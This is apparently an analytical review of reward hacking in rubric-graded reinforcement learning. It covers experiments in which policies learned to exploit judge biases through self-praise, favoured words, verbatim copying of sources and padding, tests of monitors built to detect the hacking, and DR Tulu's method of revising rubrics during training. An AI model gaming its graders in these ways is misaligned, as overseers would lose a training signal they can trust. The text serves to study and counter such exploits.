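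Wang and colleagues tested a bonus for each of four habits: using certain words ("empower" in one run), closing politely, following a rigid three-part layout, and self-praise, such as ending with a remark that the answer satisfies every requirement. They trained with each bonus on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its training score rose while its rubric score fell or stalled. The policy did not learn the polite closing on VerInstruct or the three-part layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that such text is too rare in those two cases for the policy to discover the bonus, but they did not train for longer to check.

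Hacking the rubric made the policy less capable. Training on HealthBench rubrics without a planted bias raised its benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the training score has diverged from the rubric score and the habit has become common among the top-scoring answers. Since any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of cut-offs and used the most frequent result.

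| Dataset | Habit | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

They use the *odds ratio* in the last column to explain why the policy found the bonuses at different times. It compares the odds of a habit appearing in good answers (a rubric score above 0.5) with its odds in the others, during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the habit is unrelated to quality, and 0.53 means the odds of self-praise in a good answer are about half those in a weaker one. In both datasets, the policy found the bonus later when the ratio was lower. This fits GRPO, which reinforces a good rollout as a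 whole. A habit that often accompanies good answers is reinforced with them, while one that accompanies poor answers has to overcome their low scores first.

Six runs are few, and the size of the bonus also affects how early hacking begins. For favoured words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1. If the pattern holds for research agents, a judge's biases towards headings, precise-looking figures and frequent citations would be among the first that a policy exploits, because good reports tend to have those features anyway.

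Once a policy has found a bias, it seems to exploit it more slowly when the rewarded habit is harder to produce. In five of the six runs, the habit's frequency jumped by at least 40 percent within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each habit, it used the favoured words every time and praised itself 95 percent of the time, but produced the layout only 66 percent of the time.

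Because CHERRL has a known reference step for the start of hacking in each run, it can also test methods of detecting hacking. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the training log and can run its own analyses. It sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total score, but not which part of the score was the bonus. The better of its two versions was off by 20 steps on average over the six runs. The general-purpose coding agents tried on the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

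The detector was better at finding when hacking began than at identifying the exploit. For the polite-closing run, it reported padding with remarks about the answer itself. For favoured words on HealthBench, it reported growing length, although it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence. Writing a new criterion against an exploit requires identifying it correctly. All six runs contained hacking, so the test does not show how often the detector would wrongly flag a run without hacking.

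### Why the best answers cause the most trouble

Reward models, which learn from human preferences to give an answer one overall score, had the same problem before rubrics did. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study of it by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. With enough training, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality declines, which researchers call *reward over-optimization*. The usual remedy is to periodically collect new human judgments and update the reward model, which is slow and expensive. Revising a rubric during training is a similar remedy that uses a language model instead of people.

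Zhang and colleagues ask which scoring errors do the harm. They start from an idealized account of training, in which the trained policy is the starting policy with each answer reweighted by its score:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The score *r* runs from 0 to 1, and *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a smaller *β* means heavier training. The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the weight. If the starting policy's answers are spread evenly over the range of scores, then at *β* = 0.2 the top-scoring tenth of those answers makes up 40 percent of the trained policy's answers, and the bottom tenth makes up 0.4 percent.

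Their formula also gives the average true quality after training when the scorer puts some answers in the wrong order. The next table applies it to one scorer that reverses the order of the best half of answers and another that reverses the order of the worst half. The untrained average is 0.5.

| Training | Correct order | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (*β* = 1) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
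| Moderate (*β* = 0.2) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Heavy (*β* = 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Errors in scoring the worst answers hardly matter, because the trained policy stops writing such answers. Errors in scoring the best answers have almost no visible effect under light training. With heavier training, quality improves for a while and then falls back towards its starting level, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization.

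The formula assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so it cannot represent two equally good answers where one scores higher because of padding. It also covers only answers that the starting policy could already write. It shows where scoring errors do harm, but not what they are.

Rubrics seem to be weakest at separating good answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the question alone, then measured how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference between two answers. The scores agreed for 66.2 percent of pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base, a weak model, but only 40.3 percent of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The rubrics often gave two good answers the same score, and ties counted as disagreements, so 40.3 percent does not mean they did worse than chance.

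Ties among good answers are dangerous in GRPO because it divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question deserve the same score, but the judge wrongly gives one of them a little extra. Its advantage is then 2.65, however small the extra credit. In the earlier bus example, the clearly best of four reports had an advantage of only 1.52. Other parts of the reward will usually break an exact tie, but as the real differences within a group shrink, more of the update comes from the judge's mistakes.

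When Zhang and colleagues kept training on these first rubrics, the model's results on health and finance questions peaked early and then dropped quickly. They then improved the rubrics before training by having GPT-4.1 look at the two highest-scoring answers in a pool from stronger models, write criteria to tell them apart, and repeat this with new pairs. Four rounds with answers from a varied group of models raised accuracy on the strong pairs to 47.9 percent. The trained model's win rate against Qwen3-8B on health questions rose from 21.7 to 34.4 percent. Its results still declined with continued training, but much later.

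### Exploits in research agents

None of the experiments so far in this section trained a research agent. Some of the Scale AI team's questions came from ResearchQA, one of DR Tulu's benchmarks, but their model answered without searching. Wang and colleagues used instruction-following and health questions, and Zhang and colleagues used general, health and finance questions. DR Tulu's training has the same ingredients, so the same mechanisms should apply there, though the rates could be quite different.

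DR Tulu provides much less evidence. Shao and colleagues name one exploit, copying retrieved text word for word to increase citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims attached to them. A copied sentence is always supported by the snippet it came from, so the policy can earn full citation marks without combining or explaining anything. The judge is correct that the citation supports the claim, but the reward doesn't measure whether the policy did any work with its sources. Shao and colleagues present copying as an example of what a new criterion could suppress and don't report how often it happened. The case where the policy answered a survey request with Python code also resulted from an omission in the reward.

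They do report that the training runs with the highest rewards did not always do best on the benchmarks, although reward and benchmark performance usually rose together within a single run. They conjecture that one cause is the policy learning the particular preferences of the training judge, which differs from the benchmark judges. Differences between the training and benchmark questions could produce the same result, so it is weak evidence of hacking. Wang and colleagues also list a 2026 paper on search agents with citation-based rewards among the systems that have run into judge exploitation, without naming the exploit.

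DR Tulu's reward also allows other exploits, which may or may not have occurred. The policy could cite sources for statements that nobody doubts, such as that buses carry passengers. It could pad its reports, because the score penalizes length only if a criterion does. It could also run three searches whether it needs them or not, to collect the full search reward. Invented figures are harder to guard against, because even a very capable judge would have no search results to check them against. The citation reward might penalize an invented figure, but only if the report attaches a source to it.

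The usual benchmarks could miss some of this exploitation, because exploiting a gap in the training rubrics also raises the score on any benchmark whose rubrics have the same gap. All four of DR Tulu's main benchmarks score answers with rubrics that people wrote or checked. In the Scale AI study, the medical policy trained under the stronger judge raised its HealthBench score from 21 to about 31, but the panel, working without a rubric, rated its HealthBench answers slightly below the untrained model's (4.41 against 4.64 overall).

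## How DR Tulu revises rubrics during training

In RLER, a language model reads the policy's latest rollouts for a question and adds criteria to that question's rubric, so the rubric can account for exploits and useful sources that appear during training.

### The algorithm for one question

Besides its persistent criteria, each question has a set of *active* criteria, which starts empty and can change every time the question comes up. Shao and colleagues set out the procedure as pseudocode. For one question, a training step goes as follows:

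1. The program combines the question's persistent and active criteria into its current rubric.
2. The policy answers the question eight times, searching separately each time.
3. The generator, GPT-4.1, reads the question, the eight rollouts with their search results, and the current rubric. It writes new criteria, which can be positive (for a strength) or negative (for a fault).
4. The program adds the new criteria to the active set.
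5. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the eight answers on every persistent and active criterion, including the new ones, and GRPO updates the policy.
6. For each active criterion, the program calculates the standard deviation of its eight scores.
7. The program drops every active criterion whose standard deviation is zero. If more than five are left, it keeps the five with the highest.

DR Tulu's training uses the new criteria to grade the same answers that prompted them. Saving the criteria until the question comes up again would mean waiting about 280 steps, since the training set has about 9,000 questions, and the policy might write quite differently by then.

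The program prunes criteria after scoring, so up to ten active criteria can count towards one update, five from earlier visits and five new ones. Shao and colleagues limit the set to keep down the number of judge calls. If the program never dropped criteria and the generator added five per visit, each question would have 70 active criteria by its fourteenth visit, and judging them would take 17,920 calls per step, compared with 2,560 for ten.

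Persistent criteria are never pruned, even if all eight rollouts meet them. As the earlier cost example showed, a criterion that every rollout meets doesn't affect how the rollouts compare, so keeping it does little harm beyond the extra grading. If the policy later stops comparing costs in some of its reports, the criterion separates the rollouts again and pushes the policy back toward comparing costs. An active criterion that the program has dropped can return only if the generator writes it again.

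### What the generator knows that the policy did not

Shao and colleagues explain the design in terms of *privileged information*, meaning information that the scoring side has but the policy lacked while writing. They list three kinds: rival answers to the same question, outside evidence, and a record of how the policy reached each answer.

Suppose one of the eight rollouts on electric buses finds a recent winter trial that the other seven miss. The generator receives all eight sets of search results, so it can write a criterion for reporting the trial's main finding. All eight answers are then scored on that criterion, and the one that reported the finding gains relative to the others.

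Other developers have tried to improve judges by letting them reason for longer. Shao and colleagues argue that extra information can do more than extra reasoning. This is convincing for questions of fact, since a judge can't work out the result of a trial it has never read about by reasoning alone. They also compare RLER with earlier work that adjusts the training questions to the model's ability. RLER instead adjusts the scoring, so the task gets harder as the policy improves.

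The generator may have to read about 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a novel, because it sees eight rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens each. When Shao and colleagues tried the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the generator, they had to give it only the final answers, without the search traces. They also replaced the judge in that run, so we can't tell from the result how much the search traces contribute.

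The rubric generator does not search during training, so its only new evidence is what the policy found. If all eight rollouts rely on the same poor website, the generator has only the existing rubric and the knowledge in its weights to check the site's claims against.

A second limit is that the judge does not receive the search results, so it can apply only what the criterion states. This works well for a fact, such as the result of the winter trial, but less well for verbatim copying of retrieved text. The generator can detect copying because it has both the answer and the source. A judge given the criterion "copies its sources verbatim" has only the answer and would have to guess from the style. To be checkable, the criterion would need to describe something visible in the answer or quote the copied passage.

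### The generator's instructions

Shao and colleagues ask the generator for criteria that the current rubric misses and that best separate high-quality answers from low-quality ones. They tell it to group the answers by quality, look for what distinguishes the better groups from the worse, check whether the rubric already covers those differences, and choose the criteria that discriminate best.

The generator, GPT-4.1, sees the eight answers before they are scored, so its own judgment determines which ones count as better. If it favours long answers, the criteria it writes may favour them too, even if neither the instructions nor the criteria mention length.

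The instructions also include several restrictions:

- **Number.** The generator should write between one and five criteria, and two excellent ones are better than five mediocre ones. If the rubric already covers everything important, it should return empty lists.
- **No duplicates.** A new criterion must not overlap with an existing one in meaning, although it may add detail to a broad one. The algorithm itself never compares criteria with each other, so this instruction is the only safeguard against counting the same merit twice.
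- **No mirror pairs.** The generator must not write both "provides clear explanations" and "lacks clear explanations". With weights of 1 and −1, such a pair would put a clear answer two points ahead of an unclear one instead of one point. The two would also have the same standard deviation and could take up two of the five places.
- **Caution with negative criteria.** A negative criterion should describe an active mistake. A bus report that misstates the law on battery recycling makes one, while a report that leaves recycling out only lacks a merit.

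If the answers are free of serious errors but unsophisticated, most of the new criteria should be positive, but if they share systematic faults, most should be negative. For example, Shao and colleagues say a positive criterion might reward consulting an underused data source. One fault they describe is that the policy first writes an overlong paragraph to collect points from the rubric, then adds many irrelevant statements with citations to collect the citation reward.

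The instructions partly conflict with that last purpose. Shao and colleagues want negative criteria to capture bad behaviour that is common across the rollouts, yet they tell the generator to leave out any criterion that applies equally to all of them. The generator should therefore penalise padding if three of eight rollouts pad their answers, but not if all eight do. A penalty shared by all eight would have no effect anyway, because it drops out of the GRPO update.

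The generator can also write facts without citing a source, whereas the initial search-based rubrics tie each specific detail to a snippet. The instructions for new criteria do not mention search results, and they require only a description and a short title as output. The two sample criteria, "Edge Case Handling" and "Causal Misattribution", are general. Even so, about half of the evolving criteria make concrete claims about content, so GPT-4.1 evidently picks up facts from the traces or from memory. Anyone checking one of those facts would have to find the source again.

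The output also doesn't contain a weight, so the training program has to supply one, but the published algorithm doesn't specify its value. The worked example below assumes a weight of 1 for each new positive criterion and −1 for each negative one.

The judge's instructions are also ambiguous for negative criteria. The judge rates "how appropriate the response is based on the given criterion" from 0 to 2. If the criterion is "conflates correlation with causation", one judge might give a 2 to an answer that makes this error, because it matches the description. Another might give a 2 to an answer that avoids the error, because that answer is more appropriate. With a negative weight, the second reading penalizes answers that avoid the error. GPT-4.1-mini may usually choose the intended reading, but the program's selection rule would not detect the wrong one, because swapping 0s and 2s leaves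 the standard deviation of the scores unchanged.

### How the program chooses which criteria to keep

If every score is 0 or 1 and a share *p* of the eight rollouts meets a criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is

$$\operatorname{std}=\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

The result is highest when the group splits evenly. The judge can also give half marks, which usually reduce the spread.

| Scores among eight rollouts | Standard deviation |
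|---|---|
| Four meet the criterion, four do not | 0.50 |
| Three or five meet it | 0.48 |
| Two or six meet it | 0.43 |
| One or seven meet it | 0.33 |
| Four get full marks, four get half marks | 0.25 |
| Seven get full marks, one gets half marks | 0.17 |
| All eight get the same score | 0 |

The rule suits GRPO because, among criteria of equal weight, those with the widest spread do most to separate the rollouts.

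The ranking does not use the criteria's weights. It also does not distinguish a criterion that all eight answers meet from one that all eight fail, since both have a standard deviation of zero. Dropping the first kind saves money on checking something the policy has learned, but dropping the second removes a requirement that the policy might have met later.

The program can also drop a criterion by chance, because each visit samples only eight rollouts. If the policy meets a criterion in one rollout out of ten, there is a 43 percent chance that none of the eight will meet it on a given visit, and the program will then drop it. This is less likely to happen to a criterion written on that visit, since the generator has to describe a difference between the eight answers, than to one from an earlier visit, which was written without seeing them. The generator has no record of the criteria that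 the program drops.

A criterion can also produce a wide spread of scores without separating good answers from bad ones. For example, one that rewards an even number of paragraphs would probably split the rollouts almost in half. Only the generator's judgment keeps such criteria out of the rubric.

### One update, worked through

Suppose the question about electric buses comes up for the fifth time. Its rubric has three persistent criteria, on costs, winter range and emissions, and four active criteria left from earlier visits. The real generator would have written at least five persistent criteria, but this example uses three for simplicity.

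The policy writes eight answers, A to H. The search traces show that most of the sentences in A, B and C came from one transit agency's report. D and G include new information from a trial in which a small fuel-burning heater warmed the cabin and preserved most of the winter range but produced some exhaust. D also raises the question of what would happen to the case for electric buses if the purchase grants ended.

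The generator writes three criteria. Two are positive and reward the heater trial and the point about grants. The third is negative. The judge cannot see the agency's report, so this criterion penalizes a visible symptom of the copying, which is listing findings from sources without relating them to the city's decision. The judge then scores everything.

| Criterion | Weight | Rollouts that meet it | Standard deviation | Outcome |
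|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent* | | | | |
| Compares lifetime costs | 3 | All | 0 | Stays |
| Gives measured loss of winter range | 2 | A, B fully; C, D, E, G half | 0.35 | Stays |
| Explains effect of the power grid on emissions | 1 | A, B, C, D, F | 0.48 | Stays |
| *Active, from earlier visits* | | | | |
| Gives depot charging times | 1 | All | 0 | Dropped |
| Includes the cost of replacing batteries | 1 | A, C, E | 0.48 | Kept |
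| Quotes prices without their year | −1 | E, F | 0.43 | Kept |
| Covers retraining of mechanics | 1 | H half | 0.17 | Dropped |
| *Active, new* | | | | |
| Reports the heater trial and its drawback | 1 | D, G | 0.43 | Kept |
| Lists findings without relating them to the decision | −1 | A, B, C | 0.48 | Kept |
| Considers the end of purchase grants | 1 | D | 0.33 | Kept |

The program first drops the criterion on charging times, which no longer distinguishes between responses. That leaves six active criteria, one over the limit, so it also drops the criterion on retraining mechanics, which has the lowest standard deviation. All ten criteria still count in this update.

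The next table shows how the revision changes the eight answers' scores and GRPO advantages. The middle columns give the values the answers would have received under the old rubric of seven criteria, and the last two give the values under all ten.

| Rollout | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | +1.66 | 0.64 | +0.97 |
| B | 0.78 | +0.90 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
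| C | 0.78 | +0.90 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| D | 0.67 | +0.14 | 0.73 | +1.79 |
| E | 0.56 | −0.61 | 0.45 | −0.66 |
| F | 0.44 | −1.37 | 0.36 | −1.48 |
| G | 0.56 | −0.61 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| H | 0.50 | −0.99 | 0.41 | −1.07 |

The new criteria make D, which had been close to average under the old rubric, the answer that training reinforces most, instead of the copied answer A. They also change G from an answer that training discourages to one that it mildly encourages.

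The revision weakens the copying but does not stop it. A loses one point, yet it still has a clearly positive advantage because it covers costs, range, emissions and battery replacement. GRPO therefore reinforces the whole rollout, including the copied sentences. If the negative criterion had a weight of −3, A's advantage would be about −0.05. The weight the program gives new negative criteria therefore determines whether a policy learns to avoid an exploit or only learns it more slowly.

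The group's average score falls from 0.65 to 0.53, although the answers are the same, because the new positive criteria raise the maximum by two points and few answers meet them. Training scores from a changing rubric are therefore not on a fixed scale. If the criteria get harder each time, the score could stay flat while the policy improves.

### The rewards outside the rubric

Shao and colleagues give the citation, search and format rewards small weights beside the rubric score. The citation reward is the most elaborate. A language model first extracts the claims from the report, along with the snippets cited for each one. Every claim then gets two marks:

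- *Recall* is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it does.
- *Precision* is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The program combines the two into an F1 score for each claim, and averages these over the report. It also calculates the share of cited identifiers that belong to real snippets, which exposes invented ones. The reward is

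$$r_{\text{cit}}=0.6\times\overline{F_1}+0.4\times\text{share of valid identifiers}$$

For example, a report might make ten claims. Five have citations that fully support them and score 1 each. Two have relevant citations that partly support them and score 0.67 each. One cites an irrelevant snippet and another lacks a citation it needs, so both score 0. The last is common knowledge and scores 1 without a citation. The average is 0.73. If nine of the ten identifiers in the report are real, the reward is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.80.

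Padding can raise the citation reward because the formula averages the F1 scores. If the policy adds ten irrelevant but well-supported claims to the report above, citing snippets it has already used, the average rises to 0.87 and the reward to 0.88. The citation reward has no term for relevance to the question, so the rubric has to penalize the padding.

The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, with a maximum of 1. The format reward gives 0.5 for a properly marked answer, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one search.

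The citation reward was active for only about a third of the run. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650 because it had levelled out and its many calls to outside models were slowing training. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to the end, after citation quality had dropped. That drop is consistent with the limits of rubric judging, since a criterion can ask for a citation but a judge without the snippets cannot tell whether the cited source supports the claim. The incentive to copy or pad text for a higher citation score also existed only while this reward was on.

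### How often a rubric changes

The run had 4,000 steps with 32 questions each, or 128,000 question visits. Spread over about 9,000 questions, that is roughly fourteen visits each, close to the 14.5 passes through the data that Shao and colleagues report. A question came up again about every 280 steps on average. The run took 70 days, so a rubric typically went about five days between revisions.

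The policy encounters new criteria far more often than any one question receives them. Each step can add up to 160 criteria, five for each of 32 questions, all based on what the policy has just written. If an exploit shows up in many kinds of report, criteria against it could be added to many rubrics within a few steps. But each criterion applies only to its own question, so after adding one against padding to the bus rubric, the generator still has to notice padding separately in answers to other questions. Training on one question can still change how the policy answers the others, because the same model answers all of them.

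Criteria from earlier visits are always somewhat out of date. When the bus question returns, its five surviving criteria describe differences between answers the policy wrote about 280 updates earlier. If the policy's new answers no longer differ in those ways, every rollout gets the same score on those criteria in the next round of judging, and the program then drops them.

In the small survey-paper experiment, some rollouts answered with Python code. The experiment had only one question, so the generator could revise the rubric at every step and respond to the code as soon as it appeared. In the main run, a new criterion against code on one question would not take effect until training returned to that question 280 steps later.

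The released versions of the model also differ in how many times training visited each question. rl-research's *DR-Tulu-8B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, lists versions from steps 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000, the last from February 2026. Training had visited each question only three or four times by step 1,000, and about seven times by step 1,900. If revision helps gradually, over repeated visits to the same question, the first version had little chance to benefit from it.

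## What DR Tulu's experiments show about revision

The November 2025 version of Shao and colleagues' paper describes DR Tulu at step 1,900 and includes a short experiment on revision. The ICML 2026 version describes the model at step 4,000 and reports a longer run of that experiment.

### The run and its scores

DR Tulu went through two stages of training. In the supervised stage, Qwen3-8B learned to imitate about 16,000 rollouts by GPT-5. A program discarded rollouts that broke the required format or, for short-answer questions, got the answer wrong. This stage took 136 GPU-hours.

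The reinforcement learning stage took about 27,000 GPU-hours over 4,000 steps. In November, after 1,900 steps, Shao and colleagues had seen no sign of performance plateauing. They stopped training when it began to level off.

| | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the supervised stage | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| Step 1,000 | 86.7 | 43.7 | 71.1 | 41.8 | 60.8 |
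| Step 1,900 (November 2025) | 86.8 | 50.2 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 63.7 |
| Step 4,000 (ICML 2026) | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 (sample) | 79.2 (sample) | 46.9 (copied) | 64.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

"Sample" means Shao and colleagues tested the system on only 100 questions to save money, and "copied" means they took the score from the benchmark's authors. The step-1,000 row comes from rl-research's *DR-Tulu-SFT-8B*, the supervised model's page on Hugging Face. The page doesn't give the step, but the row's scores on short questions match those Shao and colleagues report for step 1,000.

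Two of the printed numbers look wrong. Shao and colleagues give the supervised model's average as 53.9, but its four scores average 54.5, and rl-research lists the same four scores. Reinforcement learning therefore added 11.1 points on average, not the 11.7 implied by the printed average. The table also gives OpenAI's SQAv2 score as 79.6, but its four parts average 76.9, so two digits were probably swapped. Correcting this would lower OpenAI's overall average from 64.9 to 64.2.

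DR Tulu's lead over OpenAI Deep Research comes entirely from SQAv2, where half the score is for citations. OpenAI's agent is ahead by 1.0 to 3.5 points on the other three benchmarks, though 100 questions are too few to measure the one-point gap on HealthBench. Tongyi DeepResearch writes no citations, so it could not have scored above 50 on SQAv2, but DR Tulu also beats it by 4.8 to 9.0 points on the other three benchmarks.

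Shao and colleagues also built a test of 47 questions, very different from the training questions, about 24 disease-causing gene variants. They took the answers from information that medical geneticists had compiled. DR Tulu beat Gemini 3 Pro with search on the overall score but trailed the best commercial systems on final-answer correctness. It also did much better than Qwen3-8B with the same search tools, though that comparison combines the effects of both training stages.

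None of these scores isolates the effect of revision. DR Tulu also had a supervised training stage, initial rubrics based on search results, and rewards for citations, search and format, any of which could have produced the gains. Measuring what revision adds requires training the same model with and without it.

### Training with and without revision

In the November experiment, Shao and colleagues trained an early supervised version of DR Tulu for 650 steps, once with fixed search-based rubrics and once with evolving ones.

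| | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.1 | 34.3 | 67.8 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| Fixed rubrics | 83.2 | 39.3 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| Evolving rubrics | 84.9 | 38.9 | 68.7 | 40.2 | 58.2 |

Revising the rubrics raised three benchmark scores, lowered the HealthBench score slightly and added 0.9 points to the average. Fixed rubrics had added 3.1 points, so revision accounts for about a fifth of the total gain. Shao and colleagues expected the advantage of revised rubrics over fixed ones to grow with more training, because the policy would keep finding new evidence for the generator to use.

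The experiment in the ICML version runs to 2,500 steps and supports that prediction. The model trained without evolving criteria falls further behind over time, by up to 2 points. That gap is an average over three benchmarks, so it isn't directly comparable with the full run's 11.1-point gain, which is an average over four. But the finished model's average gain on any three of the four is between 9.4 and 12.6 points, so the gap is only about a fifth of the gain from reinforcement learning.

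The longer experiment includes a third run, in which the policy received random rewards, so GRPO reinforced some rollouts and discouraged others regardless of their quality. This run did worse than both of the others. The result is good evidence that rubric scores carry useful information, but it applies to fixed rubrics as much as to evolving ones.

It is unclear how much of the 2-point gap is noise, because Shao and colleagues appear to have trained each version once and give no error bars for the comparison. They did measure some of the noise in testing. When they re-evaluated the finished model with the same web browsing tool, its HealthBench score was 1.2 points higher and its SQAv2 score 1.1 points lower, although its average over four benchmarks barely changed. When they sent the same 100 queries to Google a week apart, only about six of the top ten results were the same on average.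 Grading was much more consistent. When GPT-4.1 graded the same answers twice, the average score changed by less than 0.3 points on both HealthBench and ResearchQA.

So the individual differences in the November experiment, at most 1.7 points, are close to what retesting a single model can produce. The later result is stronger because test noise would not normally make a gap grow steadily, but variation between training runs could, and nobody has measured that variation here. Shao and colleagues also ran out of search credits several times during the main run, which made searches fail and the reward dip. The reward jumped sharply around step 2,000 after a restart. If one of the compared runs had more such problems than the other, part of the gap might not be due to the rubrics.

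Even if the gap is real, it has two possible explanations. Revision may have stopped the policy from exploiting its rubrics. It may also have kept the rubrics informative by adding criteria that some rollouts fail, since a criterion that every rollout meets gives no training signal. The second explanation doesn't require any exploitation. Benchmark averages can't distinguish the two, because both lead to better reports.

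A better initial rubric may help about as much. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, having GPT-5.1 correct the rubrics once before training added 1.5 points after 75 steps. The comparison is loose because their questions and benchmarks were different, but it suggests that how much revision helps depends on how good the first rubric was.

### The single question and the Python code

A small experiment with Qwen3-8B comes closest to showing what revision does. The model sometimes answered a request for a survey paper with Python code. Shao and colleagues trained it on this request twice, once with the fixed one-criterion rubric and once with revision.

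With revision, the generator's input included rollouts that contained programs, and it wrote negative criteria against irrelevant code. As training went on, answers containing code became less common than under the fixed rubric. This is the only DR Tulu experiment that tracks a particular unwanted behaviour and compares its frequency with and without revision.

It shows that the loop can work. A language model noticed a fault that the rubric's author had not foreseen, described it in a form that the judge could score, and GRPO then reduced it. But several things made the task easier than anything in DR Tulu's main run:

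- The model saw the same question at every step, not about every 280 steps as in the main run.
- The model did not search. The experiment therefore says nothing about copied sources, invented figures or misleading citations.
- Code in a survey paper is obvious. The generator can't miss it, and the judge can recognize it from the answer alone.
- The fixed rubric in the comparison had only one narrow criterion.

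It is also unclear whether the code was reward hacking. Shao and colleagues describe it as a known quirk of Qwen models, so it came from the model's earlier training and not from pursuing the rubric score. Answers in code did not score higher than answers in prose under the initial criterion. The experiment is therefore better evidence that revision can remove an unwanted habit than that it can remove an exploit the policy has learned because it raises its reward. An exploit is harder to remove because answers that contain it score well because of it, as the copied answer did in the bus example.

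### Using a small model to write and judge the criteria

Shao and colleagues also ran the method without commercial models, using Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge. This avoids the paid calls to OpenAI's models that the main run makes at every step. But this run is hard to interpret as evidence on revision, because it changed the generator, the generator's input and the judge at once.

The Scale AI study found that a weak judge is also easier to exploit. Here the judge is the model that the policy started from, so the two may share blind spots. Benchmark scores can show whether the policy still improved, but not how much of its training score the quality of its reports justified.

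### A higher reward and a worse model

Reward and quality diverged most clearly when Shao and colleagues compared two starting points for training. They trained two policies on the same questions with the same settings, one that had gone through the supervised stage and one that was plain Qwen3-8B. The plain model earned a higher training reward but scored far lower on the benchmarks, and it made many more tool calls.

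Both runs used evolving rubrics, so revising the rubrics did not prevent the mismatch. This is only limited evidence against the method, because the benchmark comparison covers about 600 steps, in which training would have visited each question only about twice.

Shao and colleagues suggest another cause besides the differences in rubrics and judges between training and the benchmarks. Different models may exploit a reward in different ways. For example, if a weak model writes eight poor answers, the judge may choose between them on superficial features because the answers don't really differ in quality. GRPO would then reinforce those features.

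That would be a particular problem for revision, because the generator works from the same eight answers and has to find what separates the better from the worse. If all eight are poor, it may turn a superficial difference into a criterion.

Revision could also explain part of the mismatch. Each policy's rubrics are revised in response to its own rollouts, so the two runs were not graded by the same standard. A generator given weak answers may write criteria that are easy to meet, which would give the weaker policy a higher score without any hacking. Shao and colleagues also track a score on the persistent criteria alone, which would avoid this problem because those criteria never change.

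Training reward is somewhat useful for tracking a single run, where it usually rises with the benchmark scores, but it is a poor guide for choosing between runs. Selecting a starting point by training reward would have led to the wrong choice.

### Why the citation reward went off and on

Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off at step 650 to speed up training, since its score had levelled out. To test whether this did any harm, they continued training from the step-650 checkpoint to step 1,300, both with and without the reward.

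| Steps 650 to 1,300 | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the citation reward | 86.4 | 42.7 | 71.0 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without it | 86.7 | 44.7 | 71.9 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The run without the citation reward came out slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be noise. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubric, not the citation reward, drives the gains. That seems right for this stretch of training, but both runs had already spent 650 steps learning to cite under the reward. Much of the improvement on SQAv2 also comes early, with 14.4 of the full run's 16-point gain reached by step 1,000. The experiment shows that a policy that has learned to cite well can keep doing so for another 650 steps without the reward, but not that the rubric alone could have taught it to.

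It also doesn't show that the habit lasts, since citation quality later dropped and the team switched the reward back on at step 3,350. They don't say how far quality fell, but the published scores from before and after the drop give an idea of how far it recovered.

| | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| After the supervised stage | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Step 1,900 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Step 4,000 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

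Over the last 650 steps, citation scores returned to about their level at step 1,900, with slightly higher precision and slightly lower recall. All of the improvement on SQAv2 between step 1,900 and the end of training comes from the other half of its score, which measures answer content.

Rubric revision continued throughout the 2,700 steps without the citation reward. The generator had access to the rollouts' search results, so it could have noticed weak citations, but its criteria did not keep citation quality up, probably because the judge does not receive the snippets. Citations might have deteriorated faster without revision, but no run tests that. Still, a quality that can only be checked against the sources seems to need a reward that checks it directly.

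### Looking for exploitation in the finished model

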